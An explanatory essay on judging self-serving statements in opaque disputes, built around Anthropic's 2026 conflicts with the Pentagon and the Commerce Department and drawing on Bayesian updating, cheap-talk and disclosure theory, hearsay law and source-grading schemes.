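# How Outside Observers Should Judge Opaque Disputes Between AI Companies and Governments

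## What outsiders can and cannot see

When an AI company and a government are in a dispute, most of what the public learns comes from the two parties, and each benefits from being believed. A dispute is opaque when its decisive documents, meetings or evidence are secret, so outsiders depend on the parties' accounts. In 2026 the US government had two such disputes with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Journalists, policy analysts and AI safety researchers had to judge both before either was resolved, largely from statements they could not check.

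On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By about ten that night the company had taken both offline for everyone. The news site Axios published two accounts of the day in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the government cited a "national security threat", gave no further details, and told the company to take the models down within 90 minutes.

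The two accounts may be partly compatible. Ninety minutes from 1 p.m. is 2:30, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the written order arrived. The Anthropic source also told Axios that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and colleagues spoke with officials after learning that the export rules were coming. People on both sides therefore describe conversations that Friday, but they differ on whether the talks began before or after the ultimatum and whether anyone explained the threat. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune magazine, quote a source familiar with Anthropic who said the warning came with no earlier sign that officials saw Fable as a national security threat. A call log would settle the sequence, but neither account came with one.

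Each version is self-serving, meaning that it benefits its speaker if people believe it, whether or not it is true. If officials pleaded for hours, the order looks like a last resort and the company looks stubborn, but if the ultimatum came first, the order looks like an ambush. Calling a statement self-serving is not an accusation, since most of the true things that companies and ministries tell the public about themselves are self-serving too.

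### The two disputes of 2026

The first dispute was between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. On 24 February, according to Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 27 February to allow the military to use Claude for all legal purposes. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had invoked two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August. On 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic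 asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The second dispute was between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the export-control order. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce eased the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that by 1 July Anthropic had announced that the controls were lifted.

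A supply-chain-risk designation is a US government finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government work on security grounds. The law at issue in San Francisco defines the risk as one that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system to spy on it or degrade it. Herrera and Nolan note that the government had never before applied the label to a US business. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. Its defence in June rested on the claim that Amazon's finding was narrow.

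### Why so little is visible

Commerce issued its order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the department confidentially notify one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a lawyers' commentary from the first days, noted that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. The commentary had to guess the statute from press reports and Commerce's past practice with semiconductor exporters. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirmed from the text that Commerce had used an "is informed" notice and had cited the law that Just Security named. The leaked letter revealed much less about the reason for the order, because Lutnick had relied on a rule about military-intelligence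 uses without explaining which such uses the models made possible.

Security evidence is harder still to get. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Officials cannot show classified proof even when it would win them the argument, so outsiders cannot tell an official who has proof from one who has none. Publishing a full demonstration of a jailbreak can also give attackers instructions. Amazon told Axios that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. Anthropic did show the Amazon report to one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report and most commentators had not, though a little less because Anthropic chose her.

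Contract talks are normally private. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language, while newspapers covered the talks by citing "people familiar with the matter". The emails became public through the lawsuit, which forced the Pentagon to hand over its administrative record, the documents behind an official decision. Judge Lin drew on them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even Anthropic lacked part of the record at first. The formal determination against it is dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the Washington appeals court that it received the document on 19 March, ten days after suing.

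A lawsuit can make old documents public, but it also gives people a reason to stop talking. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, the Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The parties are also partly opaque to each other, so neither may be able to give an observer the whole story. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or directly observe how the military uses Claude. Michael objected that the department would have to run "a black box" controlled by a hostile party. Trade secrecy widens the gap, because Anthropic does not publish its models' numerical parameters and outside researchers therefore cannot examine them independently.

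Outsiders learn more over time, often because someone is compelled to disclose it. In July, in response to questions at a House budget hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders could not have established this on the weekend after the order, when much of the commentary appeared.

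### Who speaks, and what each gains

Anthropic had a great deal to lose. Herrera and Nolan report that when the export-control order arrived, the company had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. It told the courts that the Pentagon's designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Customers, investors and judges all treat the company better if they believe that the jailbreak was minor and the designation was a punishment. But Amodei and his colleagues also knew more than anyone outside the company about how its models behave, so their account deserves a hearing despite their stake.

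Several agencies speak for "the government", and they do not all want the same thing. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Commerce led the technical talks in June, but that the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the National Security Agency also took part. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) describes a clash between the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Bessent. Earlier in the spring, other agencies had begun testing Mythos while the Pentagon was fighting its maker in court (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, Axios, 2026). An official whose account of a dispute prevails can be vindicated and also gain influence over the next decision.

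Courts also give officials a deference that companies cannot get. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An official who persuades a judge that a matter concerns national security therefore gains an advantage. There are still serious reasons to believe officials. They see intelligence that nobody else sees, and they will be blamed if an attack they failed to prevent succeeds. But the prospect of blame also gives them a reason to overstate a danger in good faith.

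Competitors have conflicting interests. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could gain customers while Anthropic's best models were offline, but a government that can force one developer's product off the market in a day can do the same to the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stayed publicly quiet about the June order. In the Pentagon case, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of technology trade associations.

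Amazon had conflicting interests. Its warning put at risk its own investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells cloud computing to public agencies, which gives it reason to stay on good terms with the government. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had mentioned the flaw during a call already scheduled on another subject, and had stressed a worry about every leading model. The second account makes Amazon look much less like an informer, but it came from people close to the company.

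Unnamed officials and "sources close to" a company supply much of the vivid detail. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." Anonymity lets people reveal what their employers would rather hide, but it also lets them settle scores without risking their reputations, and readers cannot tell which they are doing. Reporters also have a stake, since they compete for such quotations and will need the same sources again.

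Judges are better placed than other outsiders because they have no commercial interest in the outcome and can compel documents. Being believed gives them authority and rulings that survive appeal. But they answer legal questions, using a record that the parties assemble, and must follow rules on how far to defer. Judge Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while the court majority in Washington, reviewing the parallel designation, rejected the retaliation claim.

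### Three questions that observers run together

Arguments about these disputes tend to mix up what happened, whether the company acted well, and what the government intended. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

For the first, the best evidence is a dated document or a fact that both sides concede. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced it had received an order and that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent it. When opponents agree on something that either could gain by denying, an outsider can treat it as settled. Small differences in wording matter because silence and approval are different facts and leave different records. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the government "did not object" to Fable's release, but in the later Axios article the company's position is that it had "explicit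 approval".

Judging whether Anthropic acted well requires both technical evidence and a standard of conduct. Researchers would need the jailbreak itself, tests of the same method on rival models, and a record of what the company knew before release. When Anthropic released Fable, it said it doubted that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If so, some risk remains in any release, and researchers who had all this evidence could still disagree about how much of it a careful company may accept.

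Evidence of intent includes what the decision-makers wrote to each other beforehand, how they treated comparable companies, and whether the measure fits the stated reason. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for an official act, and Anthropic alleged one in the Pentagon case. Just Security noted that some people speculated in June that the earlier designation explained the new order. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. The speculation rests on little more than the sequence of events, and an official would deny a connection whether or not one existed.

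Answering one question does not answer the next. Officials with a grudge may use a real jailbreak as a pretext. Officials can also act in good faith on a misreading of a technical report. And a company can be careless and still be punished unlawfully.

Most people approach a dispute like this with a hypothesis, a possible explanation that evidence could support or undermine, and they go wrong when they stop testing it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or overweight evidence for what one already believes. A reader of the Axios story about 12 June who already thought the administration vindictive could take the 90-minute deadline as proof of malice, while one who already thought Anthropic arrogant could take the hours of fruitless talks as proof of that. Both would be inferring a party's intent or conduct from a disputed event without having established when the talks began.

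## How much a self-serving statement proves

A statement that benefits its speaker is still evidence. Its weight depends on how readily the speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns that into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. The rule reads:

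odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence express the prior, the probability an observer gave the claim before hearing the new statement. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### A worked case

In an invented dispute, a newspaper reports that an agency made a company withdraw a product without notice. The agency says it gave a week's notice. An observer with no other information puts the chance that the agency gave notice at 50%.

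Suppose an agency that gave notice would issue this denial 95% of the time. An agency that gave none would issue it 60% of the time, and would otherwise decline to comment or change the subject. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.58. If the odds that the agency gave notice were even before the denial, they are now 1.58 to 1, a probability of 61%.

Next, suppose an agency official repeats the claim in a declaration to a court, under penalty of perjury. Cautious lawyers keep some true statements out of such documents, so the chance that a truthful agency makes the statement drops to 90%. Far fewer officials will swear to a false claim, say 15%. The ratio is now 6, and the observer who started at 50% should be 86% confident that the claim is true.

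Finally, suppose the company concedes in a filing that it did get a week's notice. Companies rarely volunteer such things, so even if the notice was real, the chance of an admission is only 30%. If there was no notice, the chance is perhaps 2%. The likelihood ratio is 15, so starting from even odds, the probability that the notice was real becomes 94%. The admission was unlikely either way, but it is strong evidence because it would have been much less likely without the notice.

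| Statement | Chance of it if notice was given | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's press denial | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 61% |
| Agency's sworn declaration | 90% | 15% | 6 | 86% |
| Company's admission | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| Five officials, one briefing, wrongly counted five times | 95% each | 60% each | 9.95 | 91% |

These inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. The last row shows a common error. Five agency officials each tell a reporter that the agency gave notice, but all five learned it at the same internal briefing. Their statements count as one piece of evidence, so the estimate should stay at 61%. A reader who treats them as independent witnesses applies the ratio of 1.58 five times and gets 91%. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting.

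The prior matters as much as the statement. A reader who thinks the agency overbearing might start at 20%, and one who thinks the company evasive might start at 80%. The press denial moves them to 28% and 86%, so they disagree about as much as before. The company's admission moves them to 79% and 98%. Weak evidence cannot bring such readers together. Each can update correctly on a month of press statements and still think the other unreasonable.

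### Talk that costs nothing

A press denial is weak evidence, even though the agency knows the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) helps explain why. It models a well-informed speaker who advises a listener whose interests differ somewhat from the speaker's own. The speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, and the listener cannot check the advice. Under these conditions, the speaker in effect reports only which of several broad categories the truth falls into.

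Their simplest case shows why. Suppose a danger can take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the public wants its response to match the danger exactly. An official knows the true value and wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the public believed exact numbers, the official would add 0.1 to the true value. If the public expected this and subtracted 0.1, the official would add more, so the public could not rely on any exact number.

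Two broad words can keep their meanings. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, and the official always wants a response 0.1 higher than the public does. The official says "mild" for anything under 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it, and the public responds to each word with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. An official who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The official prefers "mild" for smaller dangers and "serious" for larger ones, and so has no reason to lie. As the gap between what the official and the public want widens, the categories get coarser. At a gap of 0.25 or more, the official's words convey no information.

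According to the Anthropic source's account of 12 June, officials cited only a "national security threat". Under the cheap-talk model, a broad label may be all that an official with a known stake can credibly convey, even when the danger is real. That is a reason to be slower than many readers are to treat such vagueness as a bluff.

A self-serving statement gives no reason to believe the label outright. Hearing from a spokesman for the other side does not help much if that spokesman also loses nothing by lying. Vaccari notes in *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) that two speakers with opposed interests can transmit no information when neither loses anything by lying.

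Outsiders can check an official's description of an unclassified test report. Once the report is classified, the same description is close to cheap talk. The cheap-talk model fits these disputes imperfectly, though. It assumes the listener knows how far the speaker's interests diverge from their own, which outsiders watching several agencies with different aims do not. It also covers only one conversation, while officials brief the same reporters for years and can lose their trust. Classification postpones that loss, sometimes until the official has left the job.

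### What silence means

Some claims can be checked once someone produces the evidence, such as an email, a signed order or a test log. The party that holds the evidence can withhold it but cannot easily fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such cases to work that the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. They concluded that a listener should read silence as bad news for the side that stays silent.

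In a simple example, each company has a safety score from 1 to 5, with every score equally likely. It may publish its score or stay silent, but it may not publish a false one. If every company stayed silent, the public would assume the average score, 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would publish. The public would then assume that the remaining silent companies averaged 2, so those with a 3 would publish. That would lower the assumed average to 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish too. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public can infer that a silent company scored 1.

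Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the general result using a model of a salesman and a buyer. The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so he conceals facts only when this leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as full disclosure would. A buyer who understands the salesman's incentives cannot be too optimistic on average. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing, and he discloses whatever matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom noted that Grossman's argument was essentially the same.

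Milgrom also found that when the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that every unreported fact is no better than the weakest reported one. Newspaper readers are in much the same position. If a company's statement cites three reassuring tests out of twenty, the sensible guess is that the other seventeen came out no better than the weakest of the three.

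The conclusion depends on Milgrom's stated assumption that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In the invented dispute, the agency's silence would be strong evidence against it on the numbers given above. A truthful agency fails to issue the denial 5% of the time and an untruthful one 40% of the time, so silence lowers the observer's probability that the agency gave notice from 50% to 11%. But if the agency had a firm rule against commenting, as the Pentagon said it had when Anthropic asked for a rehearing, it might keep quiet 80% of the time if it had given notice and 90% of the time if it had not. Silence would then lower the probability only from 50% to 47%.

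Classified evidence falls between these cases, as the safety scores can show. Suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 1.2 points of reputation. A company with a 5 or a 4 still publishes. A company with a 3 would net 1.8 by publishing, but the public credits silent companies with 2, so it stays silent, as do companies with a 1 or a 2. The company with a 3 knows it is safer than the public believes, but correcting that belief would hurt it more than it would help. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) identifies this gap between the listener's belief and the speaker's, and separates the costs of producing evidence from the costs of hiding it. For an official, publishing a classified document may be a crime. If the penalty is severe enough, nobody publishes, and observers can learn nothing about the evidence from silence.

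A good objection to excusing officials entirely on these grounds is that the government that classifies a document can also declassify it. If a secret file supported the government's case strongly enough, someone with authority would have a reason to release part of it, so a long silence should still count a little against the case. Parties can also limit the harm from disclosure by showing the evidence to someone who will not publish it, as Anthropic did when it gave Katie Moussouris the Amazon report. A judge can read classified files in private. When a party refuses even private review, secrecy is a weaker excuse.

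People are less suspicious of silence than the theory recommends. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a version of this game. The speaker saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show or withhold it but not misstate it. Speakers earned more when listeners guessed high, and listeners earned more when they guessed accurately. Speakers showed favourable numbers, withheld unfavourable ones, and predicted quite accurately how listeners would react. Many listeners were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Their stated beliefs matched their guesses, so they were misjudging the silence rather than guessing carelessly.

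The problem appeared when people did not get repeated feedback. That is discouraging for anyone following an opaque dispute, because the withheld fact may come out years later or never. Spokesmen, by contrast, learn within hours how an audience took a "no comment".

### When rivals bring out the truth

Courts and newspapers both rely on the hope that two opponents will expose each other. Milgrom and Roberts examined this idea in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985, published in a journal in 1986). The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise their condition as follows: if the evidence is verifiable, all the information comes out when, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts added that a sophisticated listener who knows the parties' interests may not need rivals at all. An unsophisticated listener generally cannot count on competition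 to be enough, though strong opposition between the parties helps.

Later work supports the optimistic half. In one model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), disclosure is free and speakers may be as vague as they like but cannot rule out the truth. With two competing speakers, the listener always chooses as she would with full information, so she is never worse off than with one.

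In the June dispute, the side with a motive to reveal the truth may have lacked the means. Anthropic wanted people to know if Amazon's jailbreak was minor, and Commerce wanted them to know if it was grave. If it was grave for a reason that only intelligence agencies knew, such as a foreign military's plan to use it, Commerce could not lawfully publish that reason. If it was minor, Anthropic still complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and a company cannot rebut a document it has not seen.

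Rivals may also want to hide the same facts. Neither side gained from publishing a working method for getting past Fable's safeguards, and after a settlement, neither may want the public to know what it gave up. Competition reveals only the facts that at least one side wants published, so outsiders should expect to learn least about whatever embarrasses both.

Vaccari's own model drops the assumption that speakers cannot lie. Lying has drawbacks for the speaker, including the effort of faking evidence and the loss of reputation and future influence, and these grow with the size of the lie. A speaker's "reach" is the most extreme report worth making, the point at which the drawbacks equal everything gained from the lie.

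Suppose the seriousness of a flaw is rated from 0 to 10. Each party gains 10 units if it gets its way and loses 2 units for every point by which it misstates the flaw, so neither will stray more than 5 points from the truth. The government, which would only overstate the flaw, rates it 8. The company, which would only understate it, rates it 1. An observer can infer that the true rating is at least 3, because otherwise the government would have overstated it by more than 5 points, and at most 6, because otherwise the company would have understated it by more than 5.

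An observer who knew what each side would lose by lying could therefore learn quite a lot from two self-serving accounts, though not everything. In Vaccari's main result, both speakers sometimes tell the truth and sometimes misreport, so the listener learns the true state only some of the time. When the reports conflict, she assigns the burden of proof based on each side's bias and what it would lose by lying. If the two sides are alike in both respects, she does best to follow the more extreme report, since it is harder to fake.

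Classification changes this calculation because it lowers the penalty for lying. If nobody outside can check an official's figure, the penalty for each point of exaggeration might be 0.5 units instead of 2. The official could then gain from exaggerating by up to 20 points instead of 5, which is more than the whole scale, so a report of 8 rules nothing out. The company may still face a high penalty, since customers, researchers and rival laboratories can test its models. In that case, the more secretive side's statement deserves less weight, even if the official is honest.

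A costly signal is an act or statement that would be harder or riskier for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one. In Michael Spence's classic example, which Milgrom cites, able workers get more education partly to show employers that they are able. A sworn declaration works the same way, because only someone who lies risks punishment for perjury.

An expensive action is strong evidence of a party's honesty only if a dishonest party would have been much less likely to take it. Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon exposed the two sides' emails from their contract talks. A company that had misdescribed those talks would have had more to fear from a lawsuit, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic also said the designation was costing it billions of dollars, so it might have sued even if it had misdescribed the talks. The suit, though expensive, is therefore only modest evidence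 about who behaved well in the negotiations.

### Statements that hurt the speaker

In the worked case, the company's admission changed the observer's view more than anything else did. The political scientist Calvert generalised this point in 1985. He found that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker using imperfect advice should seek out advisers who share her leanings.

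An objection from a biased supporter can be stronger evidence than one from a neutral adviser. Suppose a minister thinks there is an 80% chance that a policy is sound. A neutral adviser gives the right answer 80% of the time. A keen supporter endorses the policy 95% of the time if it is sound and 60% of the time if it is not. If the neutral adviser objects, the minister's confidence falls to 50%, which leaves the decision balanced. If the supporter objects, it falls to 33%, which is enough to change the decision, because the supporter is eight times as likely to object to an unsound policy as to a sound one (40% against 5%).

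*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes. An unexpected warning from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

This calculation assumes that the supporter's leanings are known and stable, which may not be true of advisers who want to influence the outcome. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased expert, or both. A moderate increase in the expert's bias can lead the leader to drop the aligned adviser to keep the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert instead. A source's bias is likewise useful to an outside observer only up to a point.

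American courts apply a version of the same reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so contrary to the speaker's interest in money, legal claims or liberty that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution must also be supported by other circumstances.

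The Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that he was carrying it for Fredel Williamson, then refused to testify at Williamson's trial, and the judge let the agent repeat Harris's account. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Court that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker. She reasoned that these remarks do not make the rest of a confession more credible, because mixing falsehood with truth is one of the best ways to lie. Harris incriminated himself when he admitted knowing about the cocaine, but he shifted blame to someone more important when he named Williamson as its owner.

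The justices disagreed about how strict to be. Anthony Kennedy, joined by two colleagues, would also have let in some neutral remarks closely connected to a real admission. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three others, thought even Harris's admissions proved little, because police had already caught him with the drugs and he had a strong reason to please them.

Both O'Connor's rule and Ginsburg's worry carry over to press statements. In July Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing that the export-control order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. An observer can more or less accept that there was no review, because admitting it hurts his department, but the claim that none was needed is the department's defence and needs support from another source.

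When Anthropic released Fable, it said that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. This remark is harder to classify, because it concedes a weakness in the company's product but also attributes that weakness to the whole industry and gives the company an excuse for the next failure. It therefore deserves less credit than Anthropic would have earned by admitting that Fable was worse than its rivals.

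Ginsburg's point is that when a fact is about to come out anyway, a party loses little by admitting it, so the admission proves little beyond the fact itself. An observer should also ask whose interest a statement hurts. An unnamed official who says the White House mishandled an order may be damaging the administration while helping a rival department or himself.

### How well people discount interested speakers

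All of this assumes that listeners know a speaker has a stake and discount the statement by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether people do this. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full figures.

The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some played estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others played advisers, who could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In two other groups, the advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, but only one of those groups had a prominent note on the suggestions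 telling the estimators so. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance of guess from suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
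| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Estimators who read the warning marked the advice down by about $2.50 more, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. The warned estimators made larger errors than the unwarned ones and earned less, though the gap in pay fell just short of significance. The players learned the true values in three later rounds, but this did not help them.

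The experiment had a flaw that Cain acknowledged. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the right answer by accident. That is why the warned group's average guess, $18.14, looks almost perfect, even though the individual guesses varied widely and were often far off.

A follow-up with 261 people used four houses near the campus that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators had detailed information and kept the same adviser, and advisers had to write out their disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,137, and those who had disclosed their conflict suggested $255,394.

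Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. Spokesmen for a company and a government in open conflict have both reasons to exaggerate, since nobody mistakes either for a neutral party.

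A number also still influences listeners after they learn not to trust it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answers up or down, and others read that it was random. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

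Cain also recounts a 1999 mock trial by Hastie, Schkade and Payne. Some jurors heard the plaintiff ask for $15 million to $50 million, and others heard a request for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, even though the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. A company's estimate of its losses, or an official's figure for the harm avoided, can influence readers the same way.

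Other experiments are more favorable to disclosure, and Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the laboratory results conflict. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers with reputations at stake describe jars of coins to clients. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

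Students guessing at coins are very different from journalists covering the Pentagon, and experienced reporters may well be harder to fool. But Cain and Banker's objection applies to politics with some force. Most spokesmen probably believe most of what they say. A reader who checks only for lies will find few, and will then take at face value an account that honest people have slanted in their own favor.

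### How often denials turn out true

In the worked case, the shakiest number was the 60%, the chance that an agency with something to hide would deny it. In principle, an observer can replace a guess like that with a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true in comparable cases. Suppose that in 200 past accusations, half of them false, 95 of the 100 wrongly accused agencies denied the charge, and so did 60 of the 100 rightly accused. Then 95 of the 155 denials were true, or 61%, the same answer as before.

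A base rate for denials already includes the effect of the denial. If 61% of such denials are true, an observer who uses 61% as the prior and then multiplies the odds by 1.58 for the new denial counts that denial twice and gets 71% instead of 61%.

There are more cases to count in business than in politics. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, studied how companies respond to investors who bet that their share price will fall and then publish allegations against them. These disputes resemble one between an AI company and a government because both sides benefit from being believed.

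Even so, a rate drawn from short-seller disputes would not transfer easily to disputes between AI companies and governments. Short sellers pick targets they expect to be vulnerable, so their accusations are probably true more often than most. Companies choose whether to answer. The outcomes a researcher can observe, such as a regulator's penalty or corrected accounts, don't include misconduct that nobody proved.

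Stock analysts are a clearer example of how a statement becomes less informative when it is made habitually. The banks that employed them often wanted business from the companies they rated. According to figures that Cain collected, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and by 50 to 1 at the end of the decade. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it a buy or a strong buy. A "buy" from an analyst who recommends nearly everything has a likelihood ratio close to 1, though a "sell" from the same analyst would have been worth reading carefully.

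Too few public disputes between governments and AI companies have occurred, and too few have been resolved, to show how often a party denies a true accusation. An observer can look instead at earlier denials by the same spokesman or agency in cases where a court or an inquiry later established the facts. Without such a record, the observer should give a range for the chance that the party would deny a true accusation. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, a press denial raises the observer's confidence that the accusation is false from 50% to 76% at the low end of that range and 51% at the high end.

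## Grading sources and tracing a claim to its origin

To use a spokesman's earlier denials as a guide to the next one, an observer has to record how reliable the speaker has been separately from how believable the new claim is. Intelligence officers have done this since the Second World War with a scheme that British naval intelligence devised, known as the Admiralty code or the NATO system. An officer marks each report with a letter for its source and a number for its information. The US Army used these labels in the 1970s:

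| Source | Letter | Information | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely reliable | A | Confirmed by other sources | 1 |
| Usually reliable | B | Probably true | 2 |
| Fairly reliable | C | Possibly true | 3 |
| Not usually reliable | D | Doubtfully true | 4 |
| Unreliable | E | Improbable | 5 |
| Reliability cannot be judged | F | Truth cannot be judged | 6 |

The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The number reflects how well the new report fits everything else the officer knows. F and 6 mean only that the officer has no basis for judging, so they are not the worst grades. An unnamed official is an F to most readers, even if the reporter has dealt with that official for years and would give a B.

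The source and the claim need separate grades, because a careful source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. Both sides confirm that Commerce sent Anthropic an order in June, so that claim deserves a 1 whoever repeats it. The disputed claim of a 90-minute ultimatum deserves about a 3.

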